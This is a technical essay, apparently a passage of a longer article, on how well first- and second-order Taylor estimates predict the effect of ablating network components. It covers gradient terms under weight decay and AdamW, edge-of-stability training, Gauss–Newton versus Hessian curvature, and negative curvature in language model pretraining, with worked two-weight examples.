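| $0.3(1-m)^2$ | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| None until $m=0.4$, then a linear rise | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The first row could describe neurons that routinely erase part of what the head writes. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons, a small set that differs between prompts. When the head's output is removed, there is less to erase. If the erasure is proportional to the output, the gradient term alone predicts this effect exactly. The last row describes a backup that stays inactive until the head's output is mostly gone. No derivative at the intact network reflects this backup, so the estimate exaggerates the damage.

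LayerNorm repairs heads too, because removing a head usually shrinks the scale of the residual stream, from $S$ to $S'$, and so enlarges the remaining logits. If $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ is the change in the direct effect and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{logit}} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}} .$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ of the LayerNorm scale before ablation to the scale after is 1.02. Rescaling the whole logit adds 0.30 and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect because it applies to the entire logit. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30 percent of self-repair. Among the tokens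 where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effects, ablating the head shrank the scale on 91 percent under resampling, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation.

This kind of repair is smooth, so a Taylor estimate can predict much of it if the researcher lets the scale vary. Kramár and colleagues discuss a recommendation to hold the scale fixed when patching large components, because original and replacement activations tend to have similar lengths. That reasoning fails for zero ablation, and in the example the estimate with a fixed scale would be −0.5.

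Zhang and Wang's experiments indirectly test whether a gradient should include compensation. The experiments compared attribution patching, which uses the ordinary gradient, with GIM, which removes from the gradient a self-repair term caused by the attention softmax. On the five components with the largest effects, GIM was significantly less accurate in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. This makes sense if the goal is to predict an ablation, because patching a component does shift attention to other positions. On typical heads in Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the error from 4.4 to 2.6 percent, so keeping the self-repair term does not always improve the prediction.

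The measured effect of patching a head also includes self-repair, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge, so a head with a working backup will rank as unimportant even if that effect is predicted perfectly. To learn what the head contributes in the intact network, researchers should report its direct effect alongside the measured one, and remove the head together with its suspected backups.

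## Trained weights where the gradient is not zero

Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon leave out the gradient term because they assume that training ended at a minimum. Few networks are at a minimum of the loss that an ablation study measures. Molchanov and colleagues' ResNet-18 results suggest that the omission matters, since their scores lost more accuracy without the gradient term than without the curvature term.

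A gradient that is negligible for each weight can still matter for a whole component. Suppose an attention head has 49,152 output weights of size 0.05, each with a gradient of size 0.00001. If every weight has the opposite sign to its gradient, the gradient term for removing the head is about 0.025. If the signs are random, the products mostly cancel and the term is typically about 0.0001. A small gradient norm is therefore not enough reason to drop the term, because its size also depends on how well the gradient lines up with the weights being removed. Weight decay, a common training technique, lines them up exactly.

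### Where the gradient comes from

Van der Ouderaa and colleagues list several reasons why a language model may not be at a minimum when someone prunes it. Training may have stopped too early, the pruning may use a different loss from the training, and pruning in several rounds moves the weights away from any minimum they had reached. Language model training usually ends when the planned data or computation runs out, even though the loss is still falling.

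Noise also keeps the weights away from the minimum. Each training step uses the gradient on a small random batch of examples, multiplied by a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the size of the step. Along a direction with curvature $h$, let $x$ be the distance from the minimum and $\xi$ the random error in the batch gradient, with variance $s^2$. Then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,x_t - \eta\,\xi_t .$$

After many steps, the variance of $x$ settles at $\eta s^2/\big(h(2-\eta h)\big)$. The gradient on the full dataset is $hx$, so its variance is

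$$\frac{\eta h s^2}{2-\eta h}.$$

The remaining gradient is largest in directions of high curvature. When the product of the learning rate $\eta$ and the curvature $h$ is small, reducing the learning rate tenfold makes the typical gradient about three times smaller. As $\eta h$ approaches 2, the variance grows without limit.

At an exact minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over the training data is zero, but the gradient on individual examples can be nonzero. Suppose half the examples for the two-weight network have target 3 and the other half have target 5. The average loss is lowest when the output is 4, for example at $a=b=2$. Removing $a$ there raises the loss by 4 on the examples with target 3 and by 12 on those with target 5. The curvature term is 8 for both groups. Adding the gradient term, which is −4 for the first group and +4 for the second, gives the exact increase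 for each.

Interpretability researchers often work where the gradient is not zero, because they ablate components on a narrow task rather than on the training distribution. If they measure a logit difference, they have even less reason to expect a zero gradient, since training never minimised that quantity.

### Weight decay

Weight decay makes every weight slightly smaller at each training step. In its classic form, it adds a penalty to the loss, so that training minimises $L(w) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. At a minimum of this sum, the gradient of the penalised loss is zero:

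$$g + \lambda w = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = -\lambda w .$$

Zeroing a set $C$ of weights then has the gradient term

$$-\sum_{i\in C} g_i w_i = \lambda\sum_{i\in C} w_i^2 = \lambda\lVert w_C\rVert^2 .$$

The first-order term is positive for any nonzero set of weights. Weight decay keeps the weights smaller than the size that would minimise $L$, so shrinking them even slightly raises $L$.

In the two-weight network with $\lambda = 1$, the penalised minimum is at $a=b=\sqrt3$, where the output is 3 instead of 4 and the unpenalised loss is 0.5. Removing $a$ raises that loss to 8, an increase of 7.5. The curvature along $a$ is $b^2 = 3$, so the curvature term is $\tfrac12\cdot3\cdot3 = 4.5$. The gradient term is $\lambda a^2 = 3$, and the two terms add up to exactly 7.5.

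If the Hessian includes the penalty, the curvature along $a$ is 4 and the curvature term is 6. This is the correct change in the penalised loss, because removing $a$ raises the unpenalised loss by 7.5 and lowers the penalty by 1.5. It is still too low for an ablation study, which normally measures the unpenalised loss. The gradient term also doesn't fix errors from taking too large a step. If both weights go to zero, the measured increase is still 7.5, but the curvature term alone gives 15 and the full quadratic estimate gives 21.

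The same algebra limits the information in a first-order score. For an attention head, the derivative with respect to the gate equals the sum of gradient times weight over the head's output matrix. At a penalised minimum, that sum is $-\lambda$ times the matrix's squared norm, so the gradient term ranks heads by the size of their output weights, as a magnitude score would. This holds only when the gradient is averaged over the training data. A score that takes absolute values on each example before averaging, like the one Michel and colleagues used, can still contain other information.

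Filters that feed into batch normalisation are an exception. The products of gradient and weight sum to zero over each filter, so no nonzero filter can satisfy $g=-\lambda w$. Weight decay keeps shrinking the filter, while gradient steps keep lengthening it because they are perpendicular to its weights.

Language models usually train with AdamW, which decouples the decay from the gradient. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, write its update in the form

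$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta P^{-1}m - \eta\lambda w_t .$$

Here $m$ is a running average of recent gradients, and $P$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $p_i$ is roughly the typical size of recent gradients for weight $i$. If the weights have stopped moving on average, then $g_i \approx -\lambda p_i w_i$, and the gradient term for a removal is about

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in C} p_i w_i^2 .$$

Two weights of equal size have equal gradient terms under the classic penalty, but under AdamW, if one weight's gradients are typically ten times larger, its gradient term is also ten times larger. Late in training, $p_i$ probably reflects mostly noise from the small batches.

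Without that noise, $p_i$ would be close to $|g_i|$, and the balance would require either a gradient near zero or a weight of size $1/\lambda$, which is 10 at $\lambda = 0.1$. AdamW would therefore leave almost no gradient on weights of ordinary size. Training may also end before the weights reach this balance. Decay acts over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is 33,000 steps for a learning rate of 0.0003 and $\lambda = 0.1$, and the learning rate often changes during that time.

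### The edge of stability

A gradient can persist without noise or weight decay. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step. They tracked the sharpness $S$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. On a quadratic loss $\tfrac12Sx^2$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta S$. When $S$ is above $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so $x$ changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step.

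One of their experiments used a small network, 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness rose during training until it reached $2/\eta = 200$. The weights then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. Training would have diverged on a quadratic loss, but here the loss recovered and, despite many short rises, kept falling over the long run. The sharpness stayed at or just above $2/\eta$.

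Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. They found it in many architectures, including a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. When training uses small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, though larger learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower.

The learning rate therefore affects the curvature from which people compute saliencies. For a VGG image network with batch normalisation, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were small enough to avoid instability. At a learning rate of 0.16, the limit was 12.5, and training took 329 steps instead of at least 16,622. At the edge of stability, the curvature term of any ablation is at most about

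$$\tfrac12 S\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\eta}.$$

When the researchers reduced the learning rate partway through training, the sharpness immediately began to rise towards the new limit. A component's curvature term could therefore change after a learning-rate cut, even if its function stays much the same.

The oscillation also keeps the gradient from settling at zero. If the weights are displaced by $x$ along the sharpest direction, the slope there is $Sx \approx 2x/\eta$, and its sign flips at the next step. With a learning rate of 0.01, $S$ is about 200, so a displacement of 0.01 gives a slope of about 2. If an ablation then moves the weights by 0.05 along this direction, the curvature term is $\tfrac12\cdot200\cdot0.05^2 = 0.25$. The gradient term is +0.1 at one step and −0.1 at the next, so the quadratic estimate alternates between 0.35 and 0.15.

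If the loss is quadratic over this distance, both estimates are correct, and removing the component really has a different effect at the two steps. A score based only on curvature gives 0.25 both times, and one based on the absolute gradient term gives 0.1 both times. The second score partly measures how far the weights are from the bottom of the valley, so anyone who compares it between checkpoints may mistake a change in that distance for a change in what the component does.

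The nonzero gradient can disappear if training runs to convergence. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2022) constructs a simple function that shows the same behaviour. The loss oscillates but eventually converges at a point where the sharpness is just below $2/\eta$, and by then the oscillation and its gradient have died out.

### Why training recovers

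In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) traced the recovery to a negative feedback loop that comes from the cubic term of the Taylor expansion. Let $\bar w$ be the centre of the oscillation and $u$ the sharpest direction. The gradient at the displaced weights is

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + xSu + \tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S .$$

The term $xSu$ drives the weights back and forth across the valley. The term $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$ has the same sign on both sides, so it moves the weights towards lower sharpness at every step. Because it grows with $x^2$, it is negligible until the swings are large. Once the sharpness falls below $2/\eta$, the swings shrink and the sharpness can rise again.

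Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged this gradient over the oscillation. The average of $x$ is zero, but the average of $x^2$ is a positive number $\sigma^2$, so the average gradient is

$$\nabla L(\bar w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(\bar w).$$

They then chose $\sigma^2$ to keep the sharpness at $2/\eta$, which gives a differential equation for the averaged weights, called a central flow. In an image transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the real weights stayed close to the flow, and the predicted size of the oscillation matched the measured size. The derivation is informal and applies only to full-batch training.

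Averaging out the oscillation does not necessarily make the gradient zero. If the averaged weights have stopped moving while the oscillation continues, then $\nabla L(\bar w) = -\tfrac12\sigma^2\nabla S$. The oscillation acts like a penalty on sharpness, much as weight decay penalizes the size of the weights. The gradient term for an ablation $\delta$ at $\bar w$ is $-\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S^\top\delta$, which is positive when a small step along $\delta$ lowers the sharpness.

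### What unstable training implies for ablations

The 2021 paper concludes that the edge of stability is inherently non-quadratic. A quadratic estimate of an ablation could still be accurate there, because the paper's conclusion rests on many repeated steps, over which small errors in curvature accumulate. They cannot accumulate this way in a single loss estimate.

Suppose the quadratic approximation gives $\eta S = 2.02$, but the true value soon drops to 1.98. Under the approximation, each step multiplies the displacement by −1.02, so after 500 steps it is about 20,000 times as large. With the true curvature, the factor is −0.98, and the displacement nearly vanishes. The two curvatures differ by only 2 percent, so the curvature terms they give for one ablation also differ by only 2 percent.

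Optimiser steps at the edge of stability are also especially sensitive to such errors because the gradient and curvature terms of a step along the sharpest direction nearly cancel. Their sum is

$$-\eta g^2\big(1-\tfrac12\eta S\big),$$

where $g$ is the slope along that direction. This is a rise of $0.01\,\eta g^2$ when $\eta S = 2.02$ and a fall of the same size when $\eta S = 1.98$. The quadratic approximation can therefore get the sign of a training step wrong while being accurate to within 2 percent about each part. The terms of an ablation estimate have no such reason to cancel.

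The cubic term shows that curvature changes as the weights move, and an ablation usually moves them much further than a training step. This is a reason to doubt the quadratic approximation, but testing it requires measuring the curvature along the ablation, or the loss change itself.

### Critical sharpness in language models

In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) test single training steps directly. They find the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which the next update would raise the loss, and call $2/\eta_c$ the critical sharpness. They double or halve a trial learning rate until they bracket $\eta_c$, then narrow the interval. This usually takes five or six forward passes, and it requires no second derivatives, which the fast attention code used to train large models often does not support.

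For an update direction $d$, where the new weights are $w-\eta d$, the quadratic approximation predicts

$$\eta_c = \frac{2\,g^\top d}{d^\top H d}.$$

In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, this prediction closely followed the measured value throughout training, even after the sharpness had reached the edge of stability. A quadratic approximation could therefore predict how far a single step could go in these networks before the loss rose, even where it could not predict the result of hundreds of steps. This supports distinguishing single estimates from repeated steps, but only for steps much shorter than a typical ablation.

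The formula also helps to interpret Zhang and Wang's reliability score, which is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient term. For a training step, this ratio equals $\eta/\eta_c$, so it is near 1 when the learning rate is close to critical. That is well above the 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang would distrust a gradient-only estimate. The quadratic approximation still works well in these small networks, so a high score is a reason to add the curvature term but not evidence that the resulting estimate is wrong.

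Kalra and colleagues then trained GPT-style transformers on web text with AdamW. Because Adam rescales each weight's update, its stability limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$, not of $H$. While the learning rate was constant, this eigenvalue stayed near the limit and the critical sharpness fluctuated somewhat below it. Both rose when the learning rate fell at the end of training.

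They also measured published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, covering 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion tokens of more specialised training. The critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start and then rose through both stages. The learning rate fell for almost all of this time, so a model that stayed at the edge of stability would be expected to show this rise, but the rise does not prove that the model was there. Cai and colleagues tested models with up to 787 million parameters and found the regime prevalent in pretraining but absent at sufficiently small learning rates. The oscillating gradient may therefore be a bigger problem for checkpoints from the middle of training than for finished models, whose learning rate has usually fallen close to zero.

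The same method can measure how training on one dataset affects the loss on another. Kalra and colleagues computed updates for OLMo-2 7B on mixtures of mathematics and general web text, and searched for the step size at which each of several losses began to rise. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the critical sharpness for the web-text loss was about ten times as high as for the other losses. They attribute this to a sharp loss landscape. But $\eta_c$ depends on the gradient as well as the curvature, and a step that improves performance on mathematics may do little to lower the web-text loss. If the web-text loss were at an exact minimum with positive curvature along the update, any step would raise it and the critical sharpness would be infinite, however small the curvature.

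### Keeping the gradient term

The simplest remedy is to keep the gradient term. Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Size*, work out what this does to the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula. The smallest predicted loss increase from deleting weight $q$, when all the other weights can adjust, becomes

$$\frac{\big(w_q - [H^{-1}g]_q\big)^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}} - \tfrac12\,g^\top H^{-1}g .$$

In the quadratic model with a positive definite Hessian, $w - H^{-1}g$ is the minimum that training has not yet reached. The first part of the formula is the usual Surgeon saliency, computed at that minimum instead of at the current weights. The second part is the reduction in loss from moving all the weights to the minimum. It is the same for every $q$, so it affects the predicted loss but not the ranking.

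Das and colleagues drop every term that contains the gradient squared. With a diagonal Hessian, this leaves $-g_qw_q + \tfrac12H_{qq}w_q^2$, which is the quadratic estimate of the change in loss from ablating $w_q$ without changing the other weights. Interpretability researchers need this estimate, although the formula was derived for compression.

But their experiments do not test this formula. They removed half the weights of Llama-2 7B and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity is better, and the intact model's is 5.47.

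| Score for each weight | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 16.03 |
| Weight times the gradient summed over samples | 119.72 |
| Weight times the norm of the gradients across samples | 7.09 |
| Wanda (weight times activation size) | 6.92 |
| Wanda plus a multiple of weight times gradient norm | 6.86 |

Only the score in the second row uses the gradient from the Taylor expansion, and it performs much worse than weight size alone. One likely reason is that gradients from different samples mostly cancel in a well-trained model, so their sum over 128 text samples is small and noisy. Pruning by a score without curvature would also delete a weight whose summed gradient is tiny, even if its curvature is large. The norm avoids the cancellation but discards the signs, as do the absolute values in Michel and colleagues' score.

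The result is a reason not to use the gradient term alone, but it provides little evidence about adding that term to a curvature term. Researchers who add it should check how much it varies between samples, because a gradient term smaller than its own standard error may add more noise than information.

### Moving or averaging the weights

Van der Ouderaa and colleagues instead try to make the gradient smaller. Their optional first-order correction trains the model briefly between rounds of pruning, using LoRA, which learns a low-rank change to each weight matrix. When half of OPT-125M, a small language model, was removed, this correction lowered the perplexity from 49.78 to 36.50. It did not help larger models, and they suspect this is because those models overfitted the small amount of text used for pruning.

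The improvement in the small model is also hard to attribute to a better pruning estimate. The same training lowered the unpruned model's perplexity by 4.30, from 27.65 to 23.35. When the pruned model kept 70 to 90 percent of its original size, the gain was between 2.96 and 3.85, so ordinary adaptation to the text could explain all of it. The gain was larger than the unpruned model's only after heavier pruning. A more basic drawback for interpretation is that the correction changes the network, so ablations performed after it do not measure effects in the original.

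A third option is to average the weights of several checkpoints. The central flow analysis by Cohen and colleagues gives a reason to expect this to help, because the displacement along the sharpest direction averages to zero. In the earlier example, the averaged weights lie at the bottom of the valley, where the quadratic estimate is 0.25. Averaging the gradients instead is not equivalent, because their average includes $\tfrac12\sigma^2\nabla S$ in addition to $\nabla L(\bar w)$, the gradient at the average weights.

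This argument is theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested whether averaging checkpoints improves ablation estimates. Averaging two consecutive checkpoints would cancel most of a steady oscillation, because its sign flips at every step. But published checkpoints are often thousands of steps apart, so several could lie on the same side of the valley, and their average would also mix different stages of training. To predict the effect of an ablation on a particular model, it is better to keep that model's weights and include its gradient term. Averaging is more useful for finding out whether a component matters consistently over a stretch of training.

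## Negative curvature and the term that Gauss–Newton drops

Without the gradient term, a quadratic estimate can predict that a harmful ablation lowers the loss. This happens when the Hessian is indefinite (has both negative and positive eigenvalues) and the ablation moves the weights mainly along directions of negative curvature. Many methods rule out such predictions by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. But that matrix leaves out part of the curvature, and omitting it can make the estimate worse.

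### Splitting the Hessian

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs $z$, such as the logits of a classifier. By the chain rule, the slope along weight $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \sum_a \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a}\,\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial w_i}.$$

Both factors change with the weights, so differentiating again gives two terms. In matrix form,

$$H = \underbrace{J^\top H_z J}_{\text{Gauss–Newton matrix}} + \underbrace{\sum_a \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a}\,\nabla^2 z_a}_{\text{residual term}},$$

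where $J$ holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, $H_z$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $\nabla^2 z_a$ the second derivatives of output $a$ with respect to the weights. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) explains that the Gauss–Newton matrix captures the curvature of the loss function and drops the curvature of the model. It is the exact Hessian of a linearised network, whose outputs change by exactly $J\delta$.

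For any direction $v$, the Gauss–Newton curvature is $(Jv)^\top H_z(Jv)$. This cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, so any negative curvature in the Hessian comes from the residual term. For cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton curvature is the variance of the logit changes $Jv$ under the model's predicted probabilities.

The residual term vanishes when the network fits every example exactly, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is then zero. A language model never fits its data this well, since most text has several plausible continuations. For least squares, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) bounds the difference between the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix by $L_r\sum_i|r_i|$, where $r_i$ are the gaps between output and target and $L_r$ bounds the second derivatives of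 those gaps. The Gauss–Newton matrix has no parameter that can be adjusted to reduce this error, so its accuracy depends on how well the network fits the data.

The residual term can be nonzero even where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-4)^2$, the gradient is zero at $a=b=0$, but the output is 4 below its target. The Gauss–Newton matrix is zero there, so the Hessian's eigenvalues, 4 and −4, come entirely from the residual term.

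The term also contributes nothing when the outputs are linear in the weights that change. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, the outputs are piecewise linear in the weights of any single layer. The Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix therefore give the same curvature term when a filter is removed by zeroing its weights in one layer. The negative diagonal entries that caused Optimal Brain Damage's errors on ResNet-18 probably came from batch normalisation, which makes the outputs nonlinear in each gate.

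### A false decrease in the two-weight network

At $a=b=1$ the output is 1 and the loss is 4.5. Zeroing both weights takes the output to 0 and the loss to 8, so the measured loss change is 3.5. The gradient is $(-3,-3)$ and the Hessian splits into

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&-3\\-3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\delta=(-1,-1)$, the gradient term is 6. The Gauss–Newton matrix contributes 2 to the curvature term and the residual term contributes −3, so the curvature term for the full Hessian is −1.

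| Terms in the estimate | Predicted loss change |
|---|---|
| Gradient and Hessian | 5 |
| Gradient and Gauss–Newton | 8 |
| Hessian alone | −1 |
| Gauss–Newton alone | 2 |

The prediction of 8 is exact for the linearised network, whose output falls to −1 and whose loss rises to 12.5. The real output falls only to 0 because the product of the two changes adds 1 back. The residual term is this 1 times the slope of the loss with respect to the output, −3, so including it lowers the prediction to 5. The other 1.5 of the overestimate comes from the remainder.

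The Hessian term alone gives −1, even though the loss rises throughout the removal. The slope starts at 6 and the curvature at −2, so the loss at first rises more and more slowly. The Hessian term estimates how far the loss ends up below a straight line with the initial slope. Without the gradient term, the estimate leaves out the rise along that line and wrongly indicates that the loss falls.

The estimate from the Gauss–Newton matrix alone has the right sign and is off by only 1.5, the same amount as the full quadratic estimate. This is partly luck, because the Gauss–Newton estimate leaves out a gradient term of 6, a residual term of −3 and a remainder of −1.5, which mostly cancel.

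Zeroing $a$ alone has the same effect on the network. The gradient term is then 3 and the curvature term is 0.5 with either matrix, and they add up to the correct 3.5. Estimating the effect of a removal by zeroing only the smallest set of weights that achieves it can therefore also avoid spurious negative curvature.

### When removing a component really helps

Some ablations do lower the loss, as Molchanov and colleagues found for filters and *Causal Head Gating* for attention heads.

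A negative gradient term is direct evidence that a component is harmful, because it means that weakening the component slightly lowers the loss. Negative curvature means only that the slope falls as the removal proceeds. Suppose the gradient term is 0.1 and the curvature term is −0.4. The loss predicted by the quadratic model then rises for the first eighth of the removal, returns to its starting value after a quarter, and ends 0.3 below it. This prediction is right only if the curvature stays about as negative for the remaining three quarters.

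The curvature cannot stay negative indefinitely. Squared error and cross-entropy are never below zero, so a predicted decrease larger than the current loss must be wrong. The simplest way to check a smaller predicted decrease is to run the ablation.

Quadratic estimates can also miss a real decrease in the loss. At $a=b=3$ the output is 9, above the target of 4, and zeroing both weights lowers the loss from 12.5 to 8. The gradient term is −90 and the curvature term is 207, so the estimated change is a rise of 117. For zeroing only $a$, the two terms are −45 and 40.5, which add up to the true change of −4.5. A score based on curvature alone would miss the decrease in both cases.

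### Making the curvature positive

Researchers can remove negative curvature by taking absolute values of the eigenvalues, clipping negative ones to zero, adding a constant to all of them (damping), or switching to the Gauss–Newton matrix. In the example at $a=b=1$, the ablation moves the parameters entirely along the eigenvector with eigenvalue −1, so the effect of each method is easy to see. The measured loss change is 3.5.

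| Treatment | Curvature term alone | With gradient term |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 5 |
| Absolute values | 1 | 7 |
| Clipping at zero | 0 | 6 |
| Damping by 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Gauss–Newton | 2 | 8 |

Every treatment of negative curvature makes the estimate worse when the gradient term is included, and they all improve the estimate when that term is left out, but only because they prevent it from being negative.

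The treatments for negative curvature come mostly from optimisation. Newton's method and Optimal Brain Surgeon use the inverse of the curvature matrix, so a negative eigenvalue can send the weights in the wrong direction. Estimating the effect of an ablation that leaves the other weights unchanged doesn't require the inverse, so the matrix doesn't need to be made positive.

Damping is common in influence estimation, which predicts how training data affect a model. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) notes that the Hessian can be indefinite for nonlinear models, and tests a damped Gauss–Newton matrix as a substitute. For an ablation, a damping constant $\lambda$ adds $\tfrac12\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ to the predicted loss change. For an attention head with 49,152 output weights of magnitude 0.05, $\lambda = 0.01$ adds 0.61, which could easily exceed the head's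 real effect. Larger values of $\lambda$ make the predicted ranking depend more on weight size.

The Gauss–Newton matrix's good record in training networks is weak evidence that it predicts the effects of ablations. *Error whitening* (2026) argues that Gauss–Newton's advantage over Newton's method does not come from being a positive approximation to the Hessian. A matrix can therefore produce better training steps than the Hessian while giving a poorer estimate of the loss.

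### How much the residual term matters

Dauphin and colleagues found that the residual term can affect training even when its effect isn't visible in the usual accuracy figures. They trained image networks with a penalty on the size of the gradient. The update for this penalty contains the Hessian times the gradient, so both the Gauss–Newton and residual parts of the Hessian affect it. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU versions of ResNet-50 both reached 76.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Increasing the penalty strength to 0.1 improved the GELU network but made the ReLU network worse.

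They then changed the second derivatives that the software used for the activation functions, but not the functions themselves. Giving ReLU an artificial second derivative made the penalty more effective, and setting GELU's to zero made it less effective. This shows that the residual term is large enough to change the outcome of training, but not how large it is after training, when the network's errors are smaller.

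Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues (2025) derived the exact Hessian of a transformer block with one attention head in *Closing the Curvature Gap*. Softmax and LayerNorm also contribute to the residual term because their second derivatives are nonzero, so the term remains even when the neurons use ReLU. Their upper bound on curvature grows with the sixth power of the input's size for the query and key weights, but with the fourth power for the value weights. This suggests more caution with ablations that change queries or keys, although an upper bound is weak evidence about the curvature of a trained model.

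### Negative curvature during pretraining

According to Cai and colleagues, Sagun and co-authors (2016, 2017) and Alain and co-authors (2019) had already found negative Hessian eigenvalues in networks trained on small image and synthetic datasets, where they were much smaller in magnitude than the largest positive eigenvalue. Later work, including that of Ghorbani and co-authors (2019), used the Lanczos method to measure larger networks. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes this method as building a small set of perpendicular directions from repeated Hessian-vector products, then computing the eigenvalues of the Hessian restricted to them.

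Measuring the Hessian on one small batch exaggerates negative curvature. Suppose one batch has curvatures 1 and −1 along two directions, and another has −1 and 1 along the same two directions. Each batch has a lowest eigenvalue of −1, but the average Hessian is zero. Cai and colleagues saw this when they ran Lanczos on ten batches at the same checkpoint. The directions of highest curvature agreed closely across batches, but the directions of most negative curvature were nearly perpendicular.

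They therefore used a fresh batch at every step to estimate the lowest eigenvalue. Their method repeatedly multiplies a vector by $I-\eta(A+\lambda I)$, where $A$ is the curvature matrix for the current batch, $\eta$ is a small step size and $\lambda$ is a trial constant. If the average of $A$ over batches has an eigenvalue below $-\lambda$, the vector tends to grow. They searched for the smallest $\lambda$ that stops the growth and used $-\lambda$ as their estimate of the lowest eigenvalue.

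Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs of GPT-style models, which had 43, 104, 344 or 787 million parameters and were mostly trained on web text with AdamW. They define saddleness as the size of the lowest eigenvalue, if negative, divided by the largest positive one, and found values below 0.1 at most checkpoints. They call this regime the edge of convexity because the loss is nearly convex but a quadratic model of the loss still falls without limit in some directions.

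For the three larger models at the three lowest peak learning rates, 79 of 90 checkpoints had a saddleness of at most 0.1. Higher learning rates made the pattern less consistent. For the 104-million-parameter model, 44 of 60 checkpoints had a saddleness that low at peak learning rates up to 0.01. In the smallest model, the lowest eigenvalue was about −850 while the learning rate was constant. During the final decay, that eigenvalue rose to between −540 and −56, and saddleness fell from about 0.09 to 0.03 or less.

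The search always ends at a positive $\lambda$ and so always reports a negative eigenvalue, which makes the sign alone weak evidence of negative curvature. The large size of the estimates and their agreement with simulations are better evidence. At one checkpoint, the researchers simulated training on the quadratic approximation. The simulation had no clear learning rate at which it became unstable until they added about 408 to every eigenvalue to cancel the negative curvature.

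These are the eigenvalues of the Hessian after Adam's rescaling, plus the weight-decay constant of 0.1. A direction of negative curvature in the rescaled matrix corresponds to one in the ordinary Hessian, so the ordinary Hessian also has negative curvature, but its saddleness ratio can differ. For example, a Hessian with eigenvalues 10 and −1 has a saddleness of 0.1, but if Adam divides only the second by 10, the measured value is 0.01.

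Even a reliable ratio would not give the sign of the curvature term for a particular ablation. If $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of the Hessian and $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues,

$$\delta^\top H\delta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(u_i^\top\delta)^2 .$$

At a saddleness of 0.1, an ablation's squared overlap with the most negative direction must be more than ten times its squared overlap with the most positive one for the negative contribution to outweigh the positive. This is quite possible if removing a head barely moves the weights along the sharpest direction. A single Hessian-vector product is enough to check each ablation, and by Cai and colleagues' count it takes about three times the computation of a gradient.

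### Results on the edge of stability

Cai and colleagues also tested whether language models train at the edge of stability, where a slightly higher learning rate would make optimization on the quadratic approximation diverge. At each checkpoint, they held the gradient and Hessian fixed apart from batch-to-batch variation, cancelled the estimated negative curvature, and simulated 25 or 50 steps of AdamW at several learning rates. They counted a checkpoint as at the edge if the lowest learning rate at which the simulation diverged was within 10 percent of the actual one.

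At the three lowest peak learning rates, 54 of the 90 checkpoints from the larger models were at the edge. When the peak was 0.01 or more, only 12 of 90 were, mostly because training had gone past the edge. Training can still work well past the edge. The 787-million-parameter model reached its best result with a peak learning rate of 0.0025, even though the actual rate was above the critical rate at four or more of that run's ten checkpoints.

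In the smallest model, training stayed near the edge with batches of 512 and 1,024, but with batches of 256 the simulations stayed stable after the early phase. Across five datasets, the batch size at which the edge appeared correlated at 0.95 with the largest batch size that still gave nearly the best final loss, though five datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

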